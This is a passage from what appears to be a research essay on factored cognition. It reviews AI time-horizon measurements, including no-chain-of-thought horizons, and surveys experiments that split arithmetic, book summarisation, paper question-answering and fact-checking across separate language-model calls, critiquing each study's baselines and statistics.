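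p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>s</sup>)

where t is the human time for a task, p the model's chance of success, h the 50% horizon and s the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Lee also reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Model horizons therefore passed ten minutes between March 2023 and December 2024.

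By this measure, experiments that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had workers weaker than a ten-minute person, so a failure might mean only that the workers were too weak. A single unrestricted instance of Claude Opus 4.6, however, may well finish a task that would take a person five hours, so a tree of such instances succeeding at that task is weak evidence that dividing the work helped. An experimenter who wants a ten-minute worker now has to restrict the model.

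METR's tasks suit this purpose in some respects. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained, and the people who attempt them know as little of the background as a new employee or a freelancer would. A worker in HCH also knows little about the wider project. METR excludes long tasks that are easy to split up, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The 41 relay players who never found their bug had this difficulty. Such tasks are a severe test of the capability claim, which implies that even they can be divided into ten-minute pieces.

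METR lists many reasons for caution about its time horizons. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish several times faster than people. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The people it timed were professionals with about five years of experience on average, so they may get more done in ten minutes than a volunteer would. None of the original tasks involve interaction with other agents, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* and METR acknowledges. Most workers in an HCH tree, however, have to write questions for strangers and decide how far to trust the replies.

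The figures for recent models are also imprecise. Lee gives METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* that take eight hours or more. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

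For a ten-minute worker, the time-horizon measure's precision at the lower end matters more, and the measure is imprecise there too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon from three minutes to thirty. GPT-4 may therefore have been closer to a ten-minute worker than its 3.5-minute horizon suggests, and it would be hard to identify a model that matches a ten-minute worker rather than a five- or twenty-minute one.

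Success half the time is also a low standard for a worker whose answers others will build on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Fitting the curve above to those two points gives s of about 0.58. If the fit is right, the model still fails about 12% of ten-minute tasks.

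The failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a given horizon can therefore be far stronger than a ten-minute worker on one piece of a task and far weaker on the next.

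### Newer readings, and tasks that need judgement

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks much longer and more open-ended than those in the original set. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

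These weaknesses matter for HCH because workers near the top of a tree have to decide which sub-questions are worth asking and whether the answers support a conclusion, and they have no automatic way to check their decisions. A model that programs as well as a person can in ten minutes may not match that person at choosing how to divide a problem.

Measurements from real research also give shorter horizons than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If success falls with length, the 50% point is around two or three hours. Success again varied widely by kind of work, with 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam's *The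 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from similar data that METR's horizons greatly overstate what models can do in practice. But even on OpenAI's figures, an unrestricted agent is well beyond a ten-minute worker on much of this work.

### Models that may not write down their reasoning

The strictest possible step limit allows no written reasoning at all. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured time horizons under this "no chain of thought" (no-CoT) condition in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and found that they have doubled roughly every year. They estimated a time horizon of 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The conversion from minutes to tokens fails here because it equates zero tokens of thought with zero minutes, while the network does several minutes' worth of human work as it reads the question and produces the first token of the answer.

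*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, considerably higher, at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably around 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. If the new estimate is roughly right, an experimenter can forbid a current model to write down any reasoning and still have a worker at least about as strong as a person with ten minutes.

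The estimate is shaky because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to show where it begins to fail. On the 31 benchmarks with the shortest answers, the curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no upper bound. To correct for this, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the horizon to 19 minutes. A commenter objected that nothing in the data supports the assumption of total failure. He thinks Astra has no well-defined horizon without written reasoning, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. At 80% success, the horizon is only one or two minutes with or without the imaginary benchmarks, so the match with a reliable ten-minute worker is much less secure.

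The same tests show that a context limit and a step limit are not fully separate. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to 89%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more tokens to compute over. A longer prompt can therefore provide more thinking time as well as more to read, and an experimenter who gives one group of instances longer prompts has to account for both.

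Astra's horizon also varied widely with the type of task. With no written reasoning, it was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, just over a minute for chess puzzles, 28 seconds for crosswords and 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle similar to Sudoku. No single set of limits will make this model match a ten-minute worker on every piece of a large task. An experimenter would have to time people on each kind of piece and adjust the limits until the model did about as well as those people.

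## Experiments that divide arithmetic, books and scientific papers among model calls

The first experiments that divided work among language-model calls were not designed to match the model to a person with ten minutes to work. They used models from 2020 to 2023, which were probably weaker than such a person, so the failures are hard to interpret. The successes need to be compared with a baseline, and several of the experiments lacked the obvious one, a single call that gets the whole task and has room to write out its reasoning.

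### Arithmetic with GPT-3

EleutherAI, an open collective of AI researchers, chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it and because a program can generate and mark the problems. The simplest task was to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. This has to be worked out from the inside, starting with 1 − 3 = −2, then −2 × 7 = −14, 9 − 14 = −5 and −5 × 6 = −30. A problem's depth is the minimum number of operations that must be done in sequence.

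Every prompt began with ten solved examples. In the multistep condition, the examples showed each intermediate expression, and GPT-3 could write any number of steps within a 256-token limit. In the direct condition, the examples showed only problems and answers, and GPT-3 had to give a single value.

| Measure | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with written steps | 66.35% | 39.45% | 17.20% |
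| Correct when answering directly | 15.40% | 4.40% | 1.60% |
| Correct when answering directly, with padding | 13.90% | 2.75% | 1.45% |
| Wrong steps | 33.78% | 59.28% | 79.61% |
| Malformed outputs | 4.50% | 25.75% | 46.25% |

(The last two rows refer to the multistep condition. A malformed output has the wrong number of steps or a step that is not a valid expression, usually because the brackets don't balance. The share of wrong steps leaves these outputs out.)

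A network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a model that writes out its steps gets more computation as well as a written record. To separate these effects, EleutherAI included a padded condition, adding spaces before the equals sign until the direct version was as long as the multistep one. This gave GPT-3 more computation without written steps, and its scores fell slightly, so the content of the steps made the difference for GPT-3. The same may not hold for current models, since GPT-6 Astra did better at mathematics when researchers added meaningless numbers to the question.

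Written steps helped at every depth, but by depth 3 about four in five steps were wrong. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps had become too hard. One likely reason is that GPT-3 had to copy the rest of the expression each time it simplified a part, and deeper problems leave more to copy. A worker in HCH who received only "1 − 3" would not have to do this. The nested task did not divide the work that way. GPT-3 did every step in one context that contained the whole problem, which is closer to one person using scratch paper than to a tree of workers.

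EleutherAI's second task did use separate calls. It defines a series of functions, each in terms of two values of the previous one. For example:

f(x) = 4(x − 1) + 4(x + 2)

g(x) = 5f(x + 2) + 2f(x − 1)

To evaluate g(3), one call lists the values that g(3) depends on, f(5) and f(2). Other calls compute these, and a final call receives the results and combines them. A third function, h, uses two values of g, so evaluating it once requires two values of g and four of f, or seven function values including h itself. EleutherAI fixed this procedure in advance and wrote the examples, while GPT-3 generated the sub-questions and the answers.

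| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided among calls | 22.0% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Direct | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

EleutherAI concluded that factoring also works for tasks with a lot of branching. The results are weak evidence for this, partly because the scores are low. The calls in the divided version also wrote out their arithmetic step by step, while the direct version did not. Writing out the steps had quadrupled GPT-3's score on the easiest nested problems without any division among calls. The experiment had no condition in which one call wrote out the whole calculation, so the results don't show how much the separate calls contributed.

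The prompts that EleutherAI printed also contain mistakes. With the definitions above, f(5) is 4 × 4 + 4 × 7 = 44. One example in the prompt for combining results first states that f(5) = 5, then uses 44 in the calculation. All five examples in that prompt include a wrong value, although each ends with the right answer. In one, 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 becomes 35 + 38, which then becomes 76. A model that followed the pattern would ignore some of the sub-answers it received. In the prompt for choosing sub-questions, the definitions make g(5) depend on f(6) and f(2), but the example asks for f(3) and f(7). If EleutherAI ran the prompts as printed, correct ones might have produced much better scores, so the results are poor evidence either way about whether dividing the work helps.

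The last task, MathQA, consists of word problems with five possible answers, so guessing gets 20%. GPT-3 scored 21.81% without examples, 20.77% with five examples and one step, and 22.48% with five examples and two steps. EleutherAI pointed out that no single procedure solves these problems and that the worked solutions leave out important steps, such as using distance = speed × time. The solver has to find the decomposition before doing any arithmetic, and the scores give no evidence that GPT-3 could do this.

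### Summarising a book that no call can read

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment, in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. The method is a version of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, and Christiano was one of the team's two managers.

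A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and GPT-3 summarises each in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 summaries into a new text for GPT-3 to summarise, and repeats this with the new summaries until one covers the whole book. An average book has about 200 passages and 20 second-level summaries. There are usually two more levels above those, which makes roughly 225 calls per book.

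The calls were only partly isolated, because each also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. The call summarizing page 5, for example, had an outline of pages 1 to 4 but no information about anything later in the book.

The labellers who trained the model were themselves close to ten-minute workers. They took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another four to summarise it, whereas a whole book took more than 12 hours to read and over an hour to summarise. Labellers first wrote summaries for GPT-3 to imitate. Later they compared pairs of the model's summaries, and Wu and colleagues used the comparisons to train a second model that scored GPT-3's further attempts. At the start of a book, labellers usually did the passages one after another, so they knew more of the story than the model did. Ought's participants had picked up extra context in a similar way.

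For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. Some human-written summaries also received these scores, but their average rating was much higher than the model's.

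A book did not fit in GPT-3's context window, so no single-call baseline was possible. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the divided method beat earlier systems by three to four points on ROUGE, which measures word overlap and does not establish that the summaries were good. This is still a respectable result for a model that processed only a small part of the book at a time. It also shows that a model can be trained on short pieces of human work to do a task that takes a person more than half a day.

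### What the book summaries lost

Whole-book summaries received much lower ratings than the summaries at any single level of the tree. A mistake near the bottom becomes part of the text that the next call summarises, and that call cannot check the book. During training, the labellers also judged each summary only against the text it was made from, so a summary that repeated an error in that text could still get a high rating.

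Some errors arose because a passage was misleading on its own. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a request for her hand in marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. The model also often attributed one character's actions to another. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president.

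Cutting the text in better places might prevent some of these mistakes, but Wu and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for information spread thinly over a book, such as small signs that two characters are falling in love. Each sign is too minor for a chapter summary, so the romance never reaches the call that summarises the chapters. Mysteries pose a similar problem because a detail in chapter 2 may matter only in chapter 30. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment also had trouble with evidence that they could not see in any one quote.

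The ratings give some support to this explanation. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and the model's summaries of them ranked first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh and eleventh by average rating. A chapter of a history book often makes sense on its own, while a chapter of a novel depends more on what came before. But six books are too few to confirm the explanation, and nonfiction may be easier to summarise for other reasons.

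It can also help to give every model call the question that the final text must answer. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and reran the whole tree for each one, with the question included at every step. They judged that the resulting text correctly answered 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for the ordinary summaries. A call given a question about a character's sister can keep a sentence about her that would otherwise be dropped. However, each new question requires another pass through the entire book, and the calls are less isolated because they all receive the overall question.

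This result is hard to interpret because GPT-3 could have answered some questions from memory. On the same question set, NarrativeQA, GPT-3 without any summary matched or beat the best published systems on almost every measure, presumably because its training data discussed many of the books. Attaching the question to every step gave a fine-tuned GPT-3 hundreds of chances to answer from memory. In another test, the researchers replaced many of the names in a Harry Potter book, and the model still translated "you-know-who" as Voldemort. The ratings of the 2020 books are safer evidence because those books could not have been in GPT-3's training data, although the data could still have covered their authors or earlier books in a series.

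### Ought's recipes for people and models

After its trials with people, Ought built software for dividing work among model calls. The Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) is a Python library that records every call and displays the calls as a tree, in which a programmer can open any call to see its exact input and output. Ought wrote in the release announcement that it had already found ICE useful in its work on Elicit, a research assistant for finding and reading scientific papers.

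*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), the tutorial that accompanied ICE, uses "recipe" to mean a program that specifies how to divide a task. The same recipe can run in several modes. A model can answer every call, a person can type the answers, or a person can edit the model's suggestions. People and models can therefore be compared directly in the same tree, but for a fair comparison, a different person would have to answer each call.

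The Primer includes a small version of HCH, which works as follows:

1. A call receives the question and writes two to five sub-questions. The instructions tell it to make each one understandable without the original question.
2. A separate call answers each sub-question and sees nothing else.
3. A final call receives the original question, along with all the sub-questions and their answers as background, and writes the answer.

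At depth 0, the recipe skips the first two steps and just answers the question. At depth 1, it goes through the steps once. At depth 2, each sub-question gets sub-questions of its own. With five sub-questions each time, the number of calls at depth d is

N(d) = 2 + 5N(d − 1), with N(0) = 1

which gives 7 calls at depth 1, 37 at depth 2 and 187 at depth 3.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues demonstrate the recipe with the question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" At depth 0, the answer is that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. At depth 1, the answer is that the evidence is mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding no significant effect. At depth 2, the answer is that the evidence is inconclusive and more research is needed.

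The deeper answers sound more careful, but Stuhlmüller and colleagues didn't score them, and one example could not show much. No call looked up a study, so everything in the answers came from the model's training. The sub-questions also show that dividing a question can accomplish little. They were what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, and what its benefits and side effects for cognition are. The third restates the original question, so the call that receives it has to do the whole task again, much like the copy of Hugh in Vaniver's example who gets the question unchanged. At depth 2 that call can divide the question again, and the process stops only because the programmer set a maximum depth.

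The recipe is still closer to HCH than EleutherAI's or OpenAI's procedure, because the model chooses the sub-questions itself. As exercises, the Primer suggests changes such as showing each worker the questions above it in the tree, asking the sub-questions one at a time so that earlier answers can inform later ones, and letting the model decide whether to divide the question at all. The Primer also covers recipes that check an answer's reasoning step by step, an idea related to factored verification.

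### Questions about scientific papers

Ought tested more practical recipes on papers that Elicit's users might want to read. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which people repeatedly repair a recipe. The programmers run a simple recipe on papers for which they already know the right answers. When it gets one wrong, they use ICE to find the call where the mistake began. They then rewrite that part, perhaps by splitting it into smaller steps, giving it more text or changing its instructions, and run the recipe on the papers again. The scores below come from separate test sets.

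| Question | Test items | Baseline | Final recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the clinical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants in a group follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Qasper questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

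The baseline was the method that Elicit used at the time. A small model ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance, and text-davinci-002, a later member of the GPT-3 family, answered from the top paragraph alone. This method already divided the work between model calls, but if the ranking missed the right paragraph, the answering call lacked the text it needed.

The baseline wrongly classified 14 trials. All of them had used a placebo, and in every case the ranking had failed to pick the paragraph that stated this most clearly. Reppert and colleagues built a recipe with two branches. The first followed steps a person might take when reasoning about the paper. It listed the groups in the trial, described what each received, decided whether any of it looked like a placebo, and checked whether participants could tell which group they were in. The second checked each paragraph in turn for an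 indication of a placebo, then combined the answers.

Almost all of the improvement came from the second branch. The more thoughtful branch gave no clear verdict because it kept finding that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" (meaning that participants know what they are getting) scored 94%, close to the recipe's 98%. The recipe succeeded on this question by reading everything, which is useful but requires little thought.

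Describing the placebo was harder, and the keyword search succeeded for only two of the 20 trials. The final recipe collected the most relevant paragraphs from across the paper and answered from those. It got 13 right, compared with five for the baseline and six for a prompt filled with the text of the paper, which was the closest thing to a single-call baseline. If the recipe and the single prompt were equally accurate, the probability of a gap as large as 13 against six would be about 0.06 by Fisher's exact test. Papers were long for the models of the time, so the single prompt may have left out part of the text. The recipe was probably better, but 20 trials are not enough to tell by how much.

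### How much came from dividing the work

The evidence from the question about adherence, or following the treatment, is weaker than its 135 test items make it look. The papers gave information about adherence for only 56 of the 135 groups, so a program that always replied that the paper did not mention it would be right about the other 79, or 59% of the total. The baseline scored lower, and by Reppert and colleagues' count it claimed 51 times that the information was missing when it was there. The final recipe's 70% is therefore a modest improvement on a method that does not read the paper. The test items also came in clusters from the same papers, as Reppert and colleagues acknowledge, so they carry less information than 135 independent items would.

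The adherence recipe divides the work only one level deep. Separate calls each read one paragraph and estimate how likely it is that the paragraph does not mention the answer. Paragraphs with a low estimate go into a final prompt in their original order, and one call answers from all of them. This change raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. The remaining nine points of the gain came from showing the answering call a few examples written by an expert, which led it, for instance, to give figures when the paper had them. About half the gain came from better instructions to one worker and would probably have been available without dividing the work any further.

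Another change tested the idea of self-contained parts more directly. A model went through the paper and inserted missing information in square brackets, such as the names of the groups where a paragraph said only "both groups." Accuracy was then 75% for identifying the groups and 54% for adherence, both lower than with the improved choice of paragraphs alone. Reppert and colleagues thought that most of the adherence passages had already been clear enough and that the insertions added confusion. A worker can do badly at this kind of task, where text has to be made understandable to a reader who lacks the context.

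The Qasper results are more encouraging. Reppert and colleagues applied the recipe from the clinical trials to 100 questions about papers on language processing, using examples from that field, and accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. Ought had spent years looking for a strategy that would carry over to new kinds of questions. This one did, although it is for finding information in a long document, not for solving hard problems.

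People designed these recipes with the correct answers to guide them. Reppert and colleagues expected that models would eventually write the decompositions, find the errors and make the repairs themselves while working on a task. They also admitted that nearly all existing decompositions were fairly simple, even those that used hundreds of calls.

### Dividing a task only after failing at it

Later in 2023, *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues) let the model decide whether to divide a task. It used GPT-3.5 as both an executor and a planner. The executor first attempts the whole task. If it reports failure, the planner splits the task into steps, usually three to five, and the executor tries each one. If a step fails, the planner splits that step too, up to a maximum depth of three or four.

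Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar simulated house. The executor might fail because it can't find a mug. The planner would then suggest finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If finding the mug is still too hard, the planner might suggest looking on the countertop or, failing that, in the cabinet. The planner also marks whether every step must succeed or just one. Because the planner divides a task only after the executor fails at it, nobody has to predict which parts will be hard, which Ought's programmers had to do for every paper at once.

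Prasad and colleagues used three text-based environments. In ALFWorld, the model does household tasks like the one with the mug. In WebShop, it buys a product that fits a description, and in TextCraft, it makes objects from the video game Minecraft out of simpler ones.

| Method | ALFWorld (134 tasks) | WebShop (100 tasks) | TextCraft (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 43.3% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
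| Executor with repeated attempts | 47.8% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Repeated attempts with written feedback | 57.5% | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| One plan made in advance | 43.3% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| ADAPT | 71.6% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

These baselines are fairer than most of the earlier ones. When run alone, the executor received the whole task and could reason in writing between actions. The methods with repeated attempts used about as many model calls as ADAPT, so extra calls do not explain the difference. The results are also evidence against dividing everything from the start, since a fixed plan roughly halved the executor's success rate on WebShop.

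ADAPT divided harder tasks further. TextCraft objects with two layers of recipes needed 1.9 levels of division on average, and those with three layers needed 2.8. The success rate for three-layer objects rose from 1.8% to 38.7%. Prasad and colleagues also tried an executor whose prompt explained only basic actions, such as heating an object. It succeeded at 3.3% of household tasks by itself and 41.7% with the planner. This is what the capability claim predicts for a weak worker, at least on tasks that divide easily.

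These tasks are easy to divide. A Minecraft recipe lists the ingredients, and each ingredient has its own recipe, so the game supplies much of the decomposition. The workers also act in a shared world. Once one worker has found a mug, the next can pick it up without reading a report about it, whereas a worker in HCH has to put everything useful into an answer.

ADAPT depends on the executor detecting its own failures. It usually did so in these environments because the game responds to each action. A worker who misunderstands a philosophical argument gets no such response and may confidently return a wrong answer, so the planner is never called. Prasad and colleagues note that models often judge their own work poorly and suggest that question-answering might need better ways to detect failure.

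### Decompositions that models write

More recent systems give the model much more freedom in dividing the work. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that keeps a long prompt outside the model's context. The model writes code to inspect the prompt, decides how to split it, and calls itself on the pieces. It can search for a name, skip irrelevant chapters and divide the text differently for the next question, whereas OpenAI's book experiment used a fixed program to cut up every book in the same way.

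Zhang and colleagues report that this works on inputs more than ten times as long as the model's context window. With GPT-5 on four kinds of long-text task, the method's median advantage was 26% over compaction, which summarises the context when it gets too long, and 13% over Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It also beat an agent that writes code and can make sub-calls by a median of 130%, at comparable cost, so the ability to delegate was not enough by itself to match the method.

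Training can improve this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to work recursively, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. On three of the tasks it came close to GPT-5 working without recursion. Ought's volunteers needed practice to get good at the relay, and a model can apparently get some of that practice before the task begins.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) examines a simpler design that looks more like HCH. A model can pause its work, open a new context for a subtask and receive only the final answer. The intermediate reasoning is discarded, so no single context has to hold all of it. The paper proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition of this kind, and that for some problems a model with one continuous context would need an exponentially longer context. Like Ought's arguments about Turing machines, the proof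 shows that a suitable decomposition exists, but not that a model can find it.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design and defines the context limit precisely. If x<sub>t</sub> is everything the system has written by step t, an ordinary model reads x<sub>t</sub>, while a recursive model reads only Π(x<sub>t</sub>), the part that belongs to the current subtask. Other choices of Π describe models that read only the most recent text, retrieved passages or summaries. Experimenters could use this definition to compare different limits on what a worker sees.

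These newer results are better evidence than the GPT-3 experiments that models can choose for themselves a useful way to divide a task. They are weaker evidence about short-lived workers, because GPT-5 is far more capable on many tasks than a person working for ten minutes, and the long-text experiments divide an input because it is long but don't limit how long each call can think.

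## Factored verification and the effect of keeping calls apart

Dividing a task among model calls usually changes several things at once, as it did in EleutherAI's function problems. To measure the effect of isolation, an experimenter has to run the same steps both in separate contexts and in a single context. A few studies of fact-checking and question answering have come close to doing this.

### Checking a summary one claim at a time

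George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, describe a way to find hallucinations in summaries. They count a claim as hallucinated if the source text does not support it, even if the claim is true. They developed the method at Elicit, and it works as follows:

1. One call reads the summary and lists its claims.
2. For each claim, a separate call receives the claim and the source, and judges whether the source supports it.
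3. A program multiplies the resulting probabilities to estimate the chance that the whole summary is correct.
4. If the aim is to improve the summary, the model receives the critiques of the unsupported claims and rewrites the text.

If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that claim i is correct, step 3 computes

P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

With ten claims at 0.95 each, P is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. With twenty such claims it is 0.36, so a long summary can look doubtful even when every claim looks safe. The multiplication assumes that the claims are right or wrong independently. George and Stuhlmüller make this assumption for simplicity, but it fails if one misreading of the source affects several claims.

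The program flags a summary when P falls below a threshold. The paper reverses the inequality, which must be a slip, since P is the probability that the summary is correct. George and Stuhlmüller could not get probabilities from ChatGPT, so they had it reason about each claim and counted "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A single "no" makes the product zero, which amounts to the weakest-link rule that Ought had used for film reviews.

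They tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with one faithful summary and one that contains a subtle hallucination. Guessing should therefore score about 50%.

| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer after a few examples | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Chain of thought | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| List and check the claims in one prompt | 63.3% | Not tested |
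| Check each claim in a separate call | 71.2% | 76.2% |

(The first two ChatGPT scores come from HaluEval's creators. George and Stuhlmüller suspected that the benchmark's prompt, and not GPT-4's ability, explained the 30.9%.)

The last two ChatGPT scores are the most useful to compare. Listing the claims and checking them in one prompt gained only two points over ordinary chain of thought, while moving the checks into separate calls gained another eight. With 4,000 items, an eight-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But isolation may not explain the whole gap. Each separate call had instructions to give reasons and quote the document, and ChatGPT may have reasoned more briefly about each claim when it had to check them all at once.

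The isolation was also limited. Each call included the entire document and left out only the rest of the summary and the verdicts on other claims. The result suggests that ChatGPT judged claims better one at a time. The experiment didn't test how well a worker can judge a claim from a fragment of the source.

GPT-4 gained only 0.7 points over chain of thought, which is within the sampling error. Two models are too few to establish that better workers benefit less from isolation, and the two tests also differed. George and Stuhlmüller did not run the one-prompt version on GPT-4. They also changed how claims were scored, using the probability that a version of GPT-4 without chat training assigned to the word "Yes", with no written reasoning. GPT-4 might have gained more if each call had reasoned first, or both of its scores may have been close to the highest that the benchmark's labels allow.

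### Revising summaries of scientific papers

George and Stuhlmüller then took 200 real searches from Elicit and had models summarise eight abstracts in answer to each research question. To save money, they treated each sentence as a claim, checked only sentences with citations, and gave each call only the abstracts its sentence cited. Each call therefore saw only part of the source material, which is closer to the position of a worker in HCH.

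They inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with every verdict that a claim was supported, but with only 66% of the verdicts that a claim was unsupported, so they multiplied all the reported counts by two thirds.

| Model | Hallucinations per summary, adjusted | After revision | Summaries with a reported hallucination | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 | 54% | 42% |
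| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 63% | 40% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 83% | 72% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 | 87% | 82% |

The adjustment is rough because it is based on GPT-4's verdicts, whereas ChatGPT judged all the Claude summaries and some of the others. The hallucination count depends a lot on which model judges. GPT-4 found an average of 1.55 hallucinations per GPT-4 summary, while ChatGPT found 0.84.

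The size of the improvement is uncertain too, because a model often judged revisions that followed its own advice. An appendix gives unadjusted results for different combinations of critic and judge:

| Summary by | Critic | Judge | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.66 | −32% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −49% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.37 | −56% |
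| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 0.51 | −67% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.85 | −12% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.98 | +10% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 1.19 | −23% |

Hallucinations fell by a third to two thirds when the same model was critic and judge. With a different model as judge, they fell by at most 23% and in one case rose. A revision that removes whatever the critic flags will score well when the critic is also the judge, so the bottom three rows, which used a different judge, are better evidence. They suggest a much smaller benefit.

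In plain self-correction, GPT-4 read all the papers and its own summary, wrote feedback and revised the text. The average number of hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13, whereas GPT-4's claim-by-claim critiques had lowered it to 0.51. This difference may not be due only to checking claims separately, because the prompts also differed. The self-correction prompt asked for "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback and did not ask for a verdict on each sentence, so GPT-4 may have invented faults to meet that request. A fairer test would give both versions the same instructions for each sentence and change only the number of contexts.

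### Hiding the draft from the checker

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), from Meta AI and ETH Zürich, distinguishes two kinds of isolation. In its method, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, answers them, and revises the draft. The model has no source texts and relies on memory. When asked to list politicians born in New York, for example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton, but when asked where she was born, it correctly said Chicago.

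The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, and compared three versions. In the joint version, the model answered the checking questions in a context that still contained the draft. In the two-step version, it answered all the questions together in a new context without the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in its own context.

| Version | Precision on Wikidata lists | Precision on Wikipedia category lists |
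|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 |

(Precision is the share of listed items that are correct.)

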